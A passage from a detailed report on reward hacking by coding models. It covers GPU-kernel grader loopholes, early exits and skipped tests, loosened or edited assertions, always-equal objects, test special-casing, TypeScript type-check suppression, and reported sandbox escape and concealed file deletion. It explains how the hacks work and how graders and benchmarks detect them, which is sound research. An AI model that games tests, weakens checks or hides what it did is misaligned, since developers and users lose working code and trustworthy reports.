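| Program | Ban on `try` and `except` | Reachability check | Launch check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler: the kernel fails to compile and PyTorch takes over | catches | misses | catches |
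| Baseline kernel: calls the PyTorch operation directly | misses | catches | catches |
| Identity kernel: PyTorch computes, a custom kernel copies the result | misses | misses | misses |
| No-op kernel: custom kernels add zeros or multiply by ones | misses | misses | misses |
| Unused output: a custom kernel runs, the program discards its result | misses | misses | misses |
| Ghost optimization: the custom branch never runs | misses | misses | catches |
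| Forgotten kernel: the program defines a kernel but never calls it | misses | catches | catches |

Training raised the share of problems that GPT-5 solved in one attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%. Tehrani and colleagues do not report a run without the safeguards or how many hacks each one stopped, so it is unknown how much the safeguards contributed.

### Checking that the kernel ran

The launch check comes from *DR. KERNEL* (2026), in which Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained models to write Triton. Their grader hooks into the code that starts Triton kernels and records each one that runs. It runs every program in both PyTorch modes, training and evaluation, because one program had skipped the real computation in training mode. It marks any program that executes no Triton kernel in either mode as incorrect, whether the program avoided the kernel with a handler, an `if` statement or an omitted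 call.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the check, then scored both versions with the check on. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped improving after about 50 training steps in the version trained without the check, but kept rising and ended higher in the version trained with it.

When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained with the launch check on, the share of hacked programs on Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%. On Level 1, the final share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, another group's model. AutoTriton's grader checked each program's text for the marker `@triton.jit` and gave 0 if it was missing. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the launch check may not explain the whole gap. The count of hacked programs also probably leaves out those whose kernels run but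 do nothing useful, since the launch check cannot detect them.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel can run and still contribute almost nothing. In one program, the custom kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU time and PyTorch used the rest, while in a better one, custom kernels took up 86.15%. The researchers added the custom kernels' share of GPU time to the reward for correct programs and dropped most training samples in which that share was low. Together, the two changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

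Another approach is to disable the kernel and see whether the output changes. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) runs each program normally, then replaces its Triton kernel with an empty function and runs it again. If the outputs are identical, the kernel did not affect the result. This test exposes ghost optimizations and unused outputs.

Comparing the output before and after replacing the kernel with an empty function may miss a try/except fallback. In the first run, the kernel fails and the handler calls PyTorch, which produces the answer. In the second, the empty function raises no exception, so the handler never calls PyTorch and the output probably changes, as it would if the original kernel had worked. Zang and colleagues also scan the code for forbidden calls and, on Nvidia hardware, check the profiler's log for signs of a Triton kernel, which would be absent here.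 Together, the three checks stopped 13 submissions when models had one try per task and 30 when they had five.

The grader in *CUDA Agent* (2026) blocks calls to `torch.nn.functional` while the submitted program runs, so a handler that falls back on those functions causes another error. Legitimate handlers still work, but the grader blocks only the functions on its forbidden list.

The choice of check can greatly change a model's results. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules and a language model judge to check that the custom kernel does the core work. AutoTriton solved 94% of Level 2 tasks within ten attempts without this requirement, but only 1% with it. Liu and colleagues, who required only that a kernel run, counted 30.6% of AutoTriton's Level 2 programs as correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. The test conditions differ in other ways, but much of AutoTriton's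 code seems to run a custom kernel that doesn't do the core work.

Woo and colleagues' results show that a grader's reward during reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause of the habit. Qwen3-8B, a general model with no special training on kernels, fell from 56% to 0% on Level 2 under the same requirement, so it was already leaving the core work to PyTorch. On Level 1, AutoTriton and another model, KernelLLM, took such shortcuts more often than the models they started from. Woo and colleagues suggest that training without a strict check encouraged this, but KernelLLM learned by imitating code from PyTorch's compiler, without reinforcement learning.

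*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that new exploits appear after each patch and are often harder to detect, so it does not rely on automatic checks alone. It recommends reading any program that scores unusually well and comparing its speed with what the hardware can physically do. For example, an Nvidia H100 GPU needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format, so a kernel timed at less than that cannot have done the multiplication. This comparison would not expose Kevin's handler, because its speed was normal.

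## Training runs in which a clean exit counted as success

The graders for GPU kernels compared a program's output with a reference, so a handler helped only if its fallback gave the right numbers. A grader that checks only the exit status of a test run can pass a program that produces no output. In a training run that OpenAI reported in March 2025, a model learned to end programs before the tests ran, or to skip the tests. Anthropic then deliberately taught models similar shortcuts to see what else they would learn.

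### What the exit status leaves out

To grade code, a training system typically starts a test runner as a separate process and waits for it to finish. The runner runs the tests and summarizes the results in its exit status. The pytest documentation lists seven values, including 0 for success, 1 for failed tests and 5 for no tests found. The other four cover an interruption by the user, an internal error, a mistake in the command and too many warnings.

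Pytest has no exit code for skipped tests. Programmers often have good reasons to skip a test, such as when it only applies to Windows and the machine runs Linux, so pytest returns 0 even if it skipped every test. It returns 5 if it found no tests, although it has checked nothing in either case.

Another gap is that the tested code usually runs in the same process as the tests, so in Python it can end that process and choose the exit status. If the euro function exited with status 0 before the test reached its assertion, the grader would receive the same 0 as for a correct total of 250. Pytest catches an ordinary exit call inside a test and records a failure, but a plain script of assertions does not.

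| What happened | Assertions checked | Exit status |
|---|---|---|
| Every test passed | all | 0 |
| A test failed | some or all | 1 |
| pytest found no tests | none | 5 |
| pytest skipped every test | none | 0 |
| The program ended itself with status 0 before the assertions | none | 0 |

Ordinary projects can lose the same information by accident. By default, a shell script (a file of commands that run in order) continues after a command fails and returns the exit status of the last command. A script that runs the tests and then prints "done" therefore returns 0 even if the tests fail.

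### Two shortcuts that worked almost everywhere

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes training a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model received a partly finished code repository and had to make all the unit tests pass. It could view and edit files, including those that affected how the tests ran. During training it discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its sandboxed training tasks. The accompanying paper identifies them as ending the program early and skipping the tests.

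In one published example, the model added a few lines to a pytest configuration file so that the runner skipped every test. The stated reason was that a component was not yet implemented. OpenAI does not describe the grader's signal in detail, but these hacks could earn a reward only if the grader counted a run without failures as a pass.

The hacking rate rose sharply twice, once for each hack. Each time, the researchers noticed the hack and patched the bug that allowed it, and the rate eventually fell sharply. The post charts both spikes but does not state the peak rates.

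Group-relative advantages help explain how such a hack can spread so widely. Suppose one of eight attempts at a task exits early, two solve the task and five fail. With a reward of 1 for exit status 0, the early exit and the two solutions each get an advantage of +1.29, and the failures get −0.77. If no attempt solves the task, the early exit gets +2.65. Solving one task may teach the model little about the next, but the same early exit works on every task whose grader has the same bug, so training can reinforce that short piece of code thousands of times.

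The habit can also be hard to undo. Once all eight attempts in a group exit early, they receive the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. Patching the grader does not change that, because every reward falls from 1 to 0. Suppose 99% of attempts exit early and the rest solve the task 30% of the time. After the patch, only 0.3% of attempts succeed, so a group of sixteen has about a 5% chance of containing a success. The other 95% of groups do nothing to discourage the early exit.

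A developer can avoid this problem by returning to a version of the model saved before the habit spread. According to the Japanese news report *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (ITmedia, 2026), Anthropic did this in February 2026, rolling back three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after it found signs of reward hacking.

### Teaching the shortcut on purpose

In a November 2025 study by Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. They deliberately left the environments open to three hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a replication of the study, lists them. The model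 could end the program with status 0 before the assertions ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or change the test report so that failures appeared as passes. Only the early exit relies on the exit status alone. The all-equal object makes the assertions themselves succeed, which is closer to loosening them.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models, using programming-contest problems with the easy ones removed. Their prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to hack under most training settings. In another version, they left the descriptions out of the prompt and taught the models about the hacks beforehand, through about 70,000 invented articles and papers. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Knowing about a hack was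 not always enough, since a model has to try it at least once before training can reinforce it.

Jose and Stastny (2026) show more clearly in *Shallow Beliefs* how quickly a model can learn to hack its tests. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions failed. The model could pass by exiting before the assertions ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Training lasted 24 steps of four problems each, less than one full pass through the set. Some runs never learned to hack, but those that did were hacking in nearly 100% of attempts by the end. When the model had first been trained on documents that presented hacking as acceptable, nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, or 40 to 60 problems.

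These rates show how fast the habit can form under favourable conditions. They are weak evidence of how often it forms in commercial training, where honest solutions can also earn rewards and models do not normally receive a description of the hacks. OpenAI's case is better evidence of that because its model found the hacks during a run meant to teach it to program.

### Effects beyond the tests

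Anthropic's main finding was that models that had learned to hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research outside the training tasks, as Rogero (2026) summarizes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable so that using a hack is not disobedience, worked better. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of training prompts, from a request to hack at every opportunity to a warning that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do so. According to The Decoder, the strict prohibitions made sabotage and lying more likely.

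Results for inoculation prompts differed between replications. Jose and Stastny combined several tests into one misalignment score. Ordinary hacking runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and inoculation prompts brought the score close to that of models that had never learned to hack, although the inoculated models still hacked. Teaching the same message beforehand through about 56,000 documents did not help, and those runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Golechha and colleagues found weaker effects overall. In their runs with hints in the prompt, the highest average rate of misaligned behaviour was 6.4%, and inoculation prompts had no measurable benefit.

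Anthropic published a follow-up in August 2026, after incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed the incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. For the follow-up, researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew or judged to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems and altered its own reward function, ITmedia reports. It had done nothing comparable before this training. On tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, the trained model was no worse than the regular model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026). The harmful behaviour appeared when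 the prompt mentioned a grade and the model could see a grader.

### Repairing the grader

The simplest fix is for the grader to keep a list of tests that must pass and reject any attempt in which one is missing or skipped, instead of treating the absence of failures as success. This works better than forbidding programs to terminate themselves, because many legitimate programs do so, such as a command-line tool that prints its help text and exits with status 0.

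Comparing a list with a test report works only if the report is accurate. One of the hacks in Anthropic's study changed the report, which was possible because the tested code could affect the test runner. A safer grader runs the submitted code in one process and compares its output with the expected result in another process that the code cannot reach. If the euro function exits early, this grader has no total to compare with 250 and gives no reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise recommends keeping the checking program in read-only files, separate from the files the model may edit. It also advises developers to watch for changes to the checks and penalize them.

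Designers can also look for such gaps before training starts. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had an agent attack the training environments, fixed what it found and ran it again until it could not find a working exploit in any of them. A different problem recurred in their repository-repair tasks, where agents found the published fix for a bug and built their patch from it. This kind of search is also limited by the attacking agent's ability, and a later model may find more exploits.

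Anthropic's experience suggests that faulty environments are common even at a leading company. In April 2026, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed them all. ITmedia reports that the company found problems in more than 10% of those in use. That figure includes broken tasks and wrong settings as well as reward hacking, so it does not show how many graders accepted a clean exit as proof of success.

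### From an early exit to a needless handler

An early exit and a catch-all handler both hide a failure, but the early exit is easier to notice. A program that exits before doing any work is useless, and its owner will notice the first time they run it. The euro function with a catch-all handler gives the right total until a rate is missing, and its owner may not notice that the total is then wrong.

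An early exit earns a reward only if the grader counts it as a passed test, and one patch to the grader can stop that. The patch doesn't change how the handler is graded. A strict test on the faulty file already rejected the handler, and a test on a clean file still accepts it.

OpenAI's run shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide failures across nearly all its tasks when this earns a reward. To explain everyday catch-all handlers this way, researchers would have to show that the handlers also earned a reward. They could take attempts from a training run that contain such handlers, remove the handlers and grade the programs again. If the scores fell and the handlers had only hidden faults, the grader was rewarding programs for hiding faults. If the scores stayed the same, any reinforcement the handlers received came from appearing in programs that succeeded for other reasons.

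Researchers would also have to show that needless handlers became more common during training. Counting them in the finished model's code is not enough, because the model may have learned the habit from human code. Rogero notes that reward hacking does not require reinforcement learning. The best comparison would start two runs from the same model, one with the faulty grader and one with a repaired version, as Jose and Stastny did for hacking and misalignment.

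*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) made similar counts for other habits, comparing an Nvidia model before and after training that gave a reward only if every hidden test passed. On one benchmark, the share of attempts in which the model wrote its own test or scratch file rose from 14.3% to 32.6%, and the share in which it ran the tests after its last change rose from 83.9% to 91.9%. Training with a strict grader can therefore change how a model works as well as how often it succeeds.

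Such a count can also provide evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause. Anthropic (2026) examined whether its training had taught Claude biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on with a task. It found examples in training transcripts, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggested that the environments were not directly rewarding biased reasoning. A steady rate of needless handlers would similarly suggest that the environments were not directly rewarding them.

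Finally, the habit would have to carry over to ordinary work, and the evidence on that is mixed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new kinds. When asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Anthropic's follow-up model, described above, misbehaved mostly when it could see a grader. If catch-all handlers followed that pattern, users would seldom see them outside tasks that look like tests.

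The blogger Nostalgebraist, whose theory Astral Codex Ten discusses, distinguishes goal-seeking, in which a model works out a plan, from reflexes, which it produces without one. Nostalgebraist suspects that reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use and that goal-seeking does not. A catch-all handler looks more like a reflex, since a model can write one in a few familiar lines without knowing anything about the grader.

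A model can also learn to exit early without reasoning first. One reader of the post by Golechha and colleagues took a model that the group had trained and removed the reasoning it writes before an answer. The model still hacked in all 20 samples. In the example that the reader posted, the code ended the process and then defined a solution that always returned "1". If this habit spread to ordinary work, users would get programs that stop before doing anything, the opposite of Karpathy's complaint about programs that keep running when they should stop.

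Newer models offer another way to test the link. In a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Models from several other companies hacked in more than 10%. If the same training causes both hacking and needless handlers, the models that seldom hack should also write fewer needless handlers on ordinary tasks.

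## Loosened assertions and tests that cannot honestly be passed

An agent that can edit the tests can rewrite an assertion so that the faulty program satisfies it, instead of ending the program before the tests run. The test then runs in full and passes, so even a grader that checks results against a list of required tests records them all as present and passing.

### What each change lets through

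The test for the euro function loads the faulty file of exchange rates and compares the total with 250:

```python
def test_total():
    rates = load_rates("rates.csv")
    orders = [(100, "EUR"), (50, "EUR"), (80, "GBP")]
    total = total_in_euros(orders, rates)
    assert total == 250
```

An agent could widen the tolerance to 100 euros, so that the test accepts any total from 150 to 350. The total includes 80 pounds converted to euros, so any exchange rate from 0 to 2.5 would pass. Even a tolerance of 1% would accept 247.60, the total if someone types the rate as 1.22 instead of 1.25.

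If an agent replaces the comparison with `assert total is not None`, the test passes whatever number the function returns. It fails only if the function crashes or returns nothing.

Mocking means replacing a real part of the program with a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. If the test mocks `load_rates` with a clean table of rates, even the original code passes. Pytest also has a marker, `xfail`, for tests that the programmer expects to fail. A marked test that fails does not affect the exit status, and by default neither does one that passes.

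| Test | Original code (crashes) | Catch-all handler (150) | Function that always returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals 250 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Within 100 of 250 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Is not `None` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Equals 250, with rates mocked | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Marked as an expected failure | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Some tests require an exception. The shop might want the program to stop if an order uses an unknown currency:

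```python
def test_unknown_currency():
    with pytest.raises(KeyError):
        total_in_euros([(10, "XYZ")], {"EUR": 1.0})
```

The original code passes this test because the lookup raises a `KeyError`. The version with the catch-all handler skips the order and returns 0, so it fails. If an agent removes the `pytest.raises` line and keeps the call, the version with the handler passes and the original code fails because it raises the exception that the shop wanted.

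Programmers also make all these changes for good reasons. For example, they mock a payment service so that a test doesn't charge a real credit card.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Counting how often agents cheat on an ordinary benchmark is hard because someone has to read each passing program to see whether it is a genuine solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering tests so that they contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification fails the altered tests, so any pass involves a shortcut.

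They altered the tests in two ways. A one-off change gives a single test the wrong expected value. In the euro example, the test would require 251 instead of 250. A conflicting change keeps the correct assertion and adds one that contradicts it, so the same three orders would have to total both 250 and 251.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 hard programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified supplied 349 repairs to open-source Python projects. Each task has a one-off and a conflicting version, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the test changes for both. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test against the project's real fix and against the unrepaired code, and removed the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not run this check for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

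The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, learning after each submission which tests had failed. Their instructions were to leave the tests unmodified and to stop if a test was flawed or contradicted the specification. An agent that followed these instructions would score zero, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

Zhong and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. All eight date from 2025 or earlier.

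| Model | Tasks | Change to the tests | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench | one-off | 76% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench | conflicting | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | conflicting | 50% |
| o3 | SWE-bench | conflicting | 49% |
| Average of the models | SWE-bench | conflicting | 38% |
| o3 | LiveCodeBench | conflicting | 33% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | one-off | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | conflicting | 1% |

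More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to understand a code base even to take a shortcut in it. In the GPU training runs, by contrast, hacking appeared mainly on tasks that were too hard for the model, because the model could earn the reward honestly on easier ones. It can't do that on an impossible task, which no honest program passes, however easy the original was.

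The conflicting tests give a cleaner measurement than the one-off tests because no honest program can return two different answers for the same input. A one-off test may require something the specification doesn't rule out, such as a different wording for an error message. An agent could then pass the test without breaking any written rule, and the task would still get through the quality check because the project's real fix fails that test.

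### How the models passed

Only some of the shortcuts loosened an assertion. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful attempts into four main types:

- The agent edits the test.
- The agent changes what "equal" means. GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a class that counted as equal to any string, so the code matched both of the values that a test demanded.
- The agent keeps a record between calls. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to a database client so that the second call returned a different name from the first.
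- The agent writes a special case for the test. GPT-4.1 checked for the exact attribute name that a test used and returned the string that the test expected.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the test in more than 79% of their successful attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four types more than 14% of the time. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases.

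A reviewer or a simple script can spot an edited test by checking for changes to test files. The other three types leave the tests untouched and put the deception in the program itself, where users will run it. For example, a class that counts as equal to any string could make later comparisons throughout the project succeed when they should fail.

### What lowered the rate

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest also asked the agent to pass all the tests, and the next loosest omitted that request. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either prompt. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to contort the code to pass. It cut the cheating rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3, with no statistically significant effect on the original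 problems.

The strict prompt helped much less on SWE-bench, where it reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% under a looser prompt to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

One reason may be that the strict prompt told agents to stop, but an agent that refused to pass a flawed test received another message that its submission had failed and had to continue. When the researchers let agents end the task by submitting a string to request human intervention, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. The agents' scores on the original benchmark fell only slightly.

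Repeated feedback had a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original benchmark from 80% to 83%.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Making the tests read-only let agents keep checking their work while preventing them from gaining anything by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on edits. Agents could still write special cases for the tests or redefine equality.

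These remedies worked on shortcuts the researchers already knew about. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in tasks done in a computer terminal, partly to study whether a prompt can also prevent exploits its writer did not anticipate.

### Rates for the models of late 2026

The 2025 rates are a poor guide to current models. The newest broad measurement is a benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on 1 December 2026. Averaged over the benchmark's scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Gray Swan describes the scenarios as ordinary tasks.

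The benchmark's scenarios cover much more than tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 11 environments and counts three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

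The rates of 54% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra are therefore not comparable. Gray Swan's average covers all three kinds of cheating, so a model could have a low average and still edit tests when it has the chance. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot judge how closely any of them resembles an impossible test. Running ImpossibleBench on the newer models would give a direct comparison.

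The rates are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% as well, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Differences between companies are much larger than that range. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

According to TechRadar, Gray Swan's report argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheated independently at 0.8% of its opportunities, the chance that it would cheat at least once in 100 opportunities would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be about 98%.

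### Changes to tests in real projects

In *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents edited existing tests infrequently. One would expect frequent edits if agents routinely weakened tests to get their code accepted. The study compared 6,582 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) made with coding agents and 3,122 made mainly by people, all from GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. About the same share of each group included tests, 42.9% with agents and 40.0% without.

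The researchers then read a sample of the pull requests that included tests. The table shows the share that changed both the program and its tests, by type of test change.

| Change to tests | With agents (339 read) | Mainly human (294 read) |
|---|---|---|
| Added new tests | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| Modified existing tests | 20.6% | 43.5% |
| Deleted tests | 0.9% | 4.8% |

These figures count edits to tests but do not measure whether the edits weakened them. A human who modifies a test may be updating it for a new feature, and a larger share of agents' rarer edits may loosen assertions. An agent can also add a weak test without changing an old one. Milanese and colleagues looked for signs of poorly written tests, such as tests with no recognizable assertion, and found only negligible differences between the two groups. They did not measure mocking separately, so their results do not show whether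 agents' new tests exercise the real program or stand-ins for it.

A developer may reject an agent's worst edits before anyone opens a pull request, but transcripts of coding sessions still include them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions. In one, an agent had to convert integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It removed a test that was still failing, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests. Other agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and did so anyway.

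Zhang found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without permission, in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.0% of sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce. Monitor evasion includes merging code without authorization as well as disabling tests, so 1.9% is not the rate of test tampering. The count also excludes milder cases, which might well include slightly loosened assertions.

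User complaints are even less useful for estimating the rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, and its classifier labelled 45 of them as test tampering. People report what they notice, and they can notice a deleted test file more easily than a widened tolerance.

### When the test is wrong

Changing a test can be legitimate. Suppose the pound falls to 1.20 euros and the shop updates the rate in its file. The correct total is now 150 + 80 × 1.20 = 246, so an agent is right to change the expected total in the test from 250 to 246.

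Faulty tests are common even in well-known benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, the source of ImpossibleBench's larger task set, after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. An agent that treats every failing test as proof that the program is wrong will sometimes break correct code to make a faulty test pass.

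ImpossibleBench counts some corrections as cheating. One altered test for the scikit-learn library wrongly required a copied object to refer to a different class from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed "is not" to "is" and explained why in a comment. The edit made the assertion correct, but Zhong and colleagues counted it as cheating because the agent had been explicitly told to leave the tests alone. A project owner who had given no such instruction might have welcomed the edit. The benchmark's cheating rates combine corrections like this one with edits that weakened a sound assertion. They therefore measure how often models disobeyed, and may overstate how often models made a test worse, especially for the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, which mostly edited tests.

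The best evidence that a change to a test is a correction is a source outside the program for the new expected value. Anyone can calculate 246 from the orders and the new exchange rate. If the agent runs the program with the handler, gets 150 and copies that number into the test, the value comes only from the program the test is supposed to check. A reviewer can also run the new test on a version with a known fault. The version with the handler returns 150, so it fails a test that requires 246 but passes one that requires "at least 0".

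An agent's explanation is weaker evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, and 72% of the reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, as Rogero reports. Thaman concluded that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated database setting that the task said to stop using, and justified this as "backward compatibility". The explanation convinced the model checking for cheating. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

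Language model judges detect cheating better on small programs than on larger ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on LiveCodeBench problems: hidden tests, language model judges and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. In ImpossibleBench, judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 57% to 65%, even though they were instructed to answer "cheating" when unsure.

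## Type checks and lint warnings switched off, with and without rules

An agent can switch off a type check or a lint warning by adding one word or one comment to the program. The checker then reports nothing. The test files don't change either, so a reviewer can't find the suppression there, as they could if the agent had edited a test.

### What a type checker proves

TypeScript is JavaScript with declared types. Its compiler checks the types, removes them and writes out ordinary JavaScript. In TypeScript, the euro function might look like this:

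```typescript
function totalInEuros(orders: [number, string][],
                      rates: Map<string, number>): number {
  let total = 0;
  for (const [amount, currency] of orders) {
    const rate = rates.get(currency);
    total += amount * rate;      // error: 'rate' is possibly 'undefined'
  }
  return total;
}
```

The lookup returns a number if the table has the currency and the empty value `undefined` if it doesn't. With strict null checks on, the compiler reports the multiplication as an error. If it reports no errors, it has shown that no line multiplies by a missing value, provided the declared types are right. Unlike a test, this check covers every possible list of orders. It can't detect a wrong rate, because 1.22 and 1.25 are both numbers. TypeScript's designers also left some gaps in its rules for convenience.

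An honest repair deals with the missing value before the multiplication:

```typescript
    if (rate === undefined) throw new Error(`No rate for ${currency}`);
```

After this line, the compiler treats `rate` as a number, and the proof is complete. Three shortcuts remove the error message without completing the proof:

- **The type `any`.** If the agent writes `const rate: any = rates.get(currency)`, the compiler accepts every later use of `rate`, even a call to a text function that numbers don't have. Values that the program reads from `rate` also have the type `any`, so the gap can spread.
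- **A non-null assertion.** The exclamation mark in `rates.get(currency)!` is the programmer's word that the value is never missing. The compiler still treats it as a number and reports other misuses.
- **A suppression comment.** The comment `// @ts-ignore` hides every type error on the next line, including errors that a later edit introduces there. Checking continues as normal on the other lines.

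None of the three affects what the program does. The compiler removes the type and the exclamation mark when it writes the JavaScript, and a comment has no effect when the program runs. The Python lookup with a suppression comment still crashed, but JavaScript is more permissive. *To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) gives the example of squaring the letter "a", which evaluates to `NaN`, short for "not a number". Multiplying 80 by `undefined` also gives `NaN`, and adding that to 150 leaves a total of `NaN` when the program ends normally.

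| Version | Compiler's report | Result if the pound's rate is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lookup | possible missing value | `NaN`, exit status 0 |
| `any` | none | `NaN`, exit status 0 |
| Non-null assertion | none | `NaN`, exit status 0 |
| Suppression comment | none | `NaN`, exit status 0 |
| Check that throws an error | none | stops and names the currency |

In this example the compiler's report is the only warning before the wrong total appears, and each shortcut removes it.

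Programmers have legitimate uses for `any`. Bogner and Merkel mention the common case of a team that moves a JavaScript project to TypeScript and gradually replaces each `any` with a precise type. In the 305 TypeScript applications they studied, projects that used `any` more tended to have more code smells, code that was harder to understand and slower bug fixes, but the correlations were weak, between 0.17 and 0.26. They found no significant correlation between the use of `any` and the share of commits that fixed bugs.

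### Nine times as many

In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) compared how coding agents and people use type constructs. Their data came from AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They expected agents to exploit the type system to get past checks instead of solving the underlying problems.

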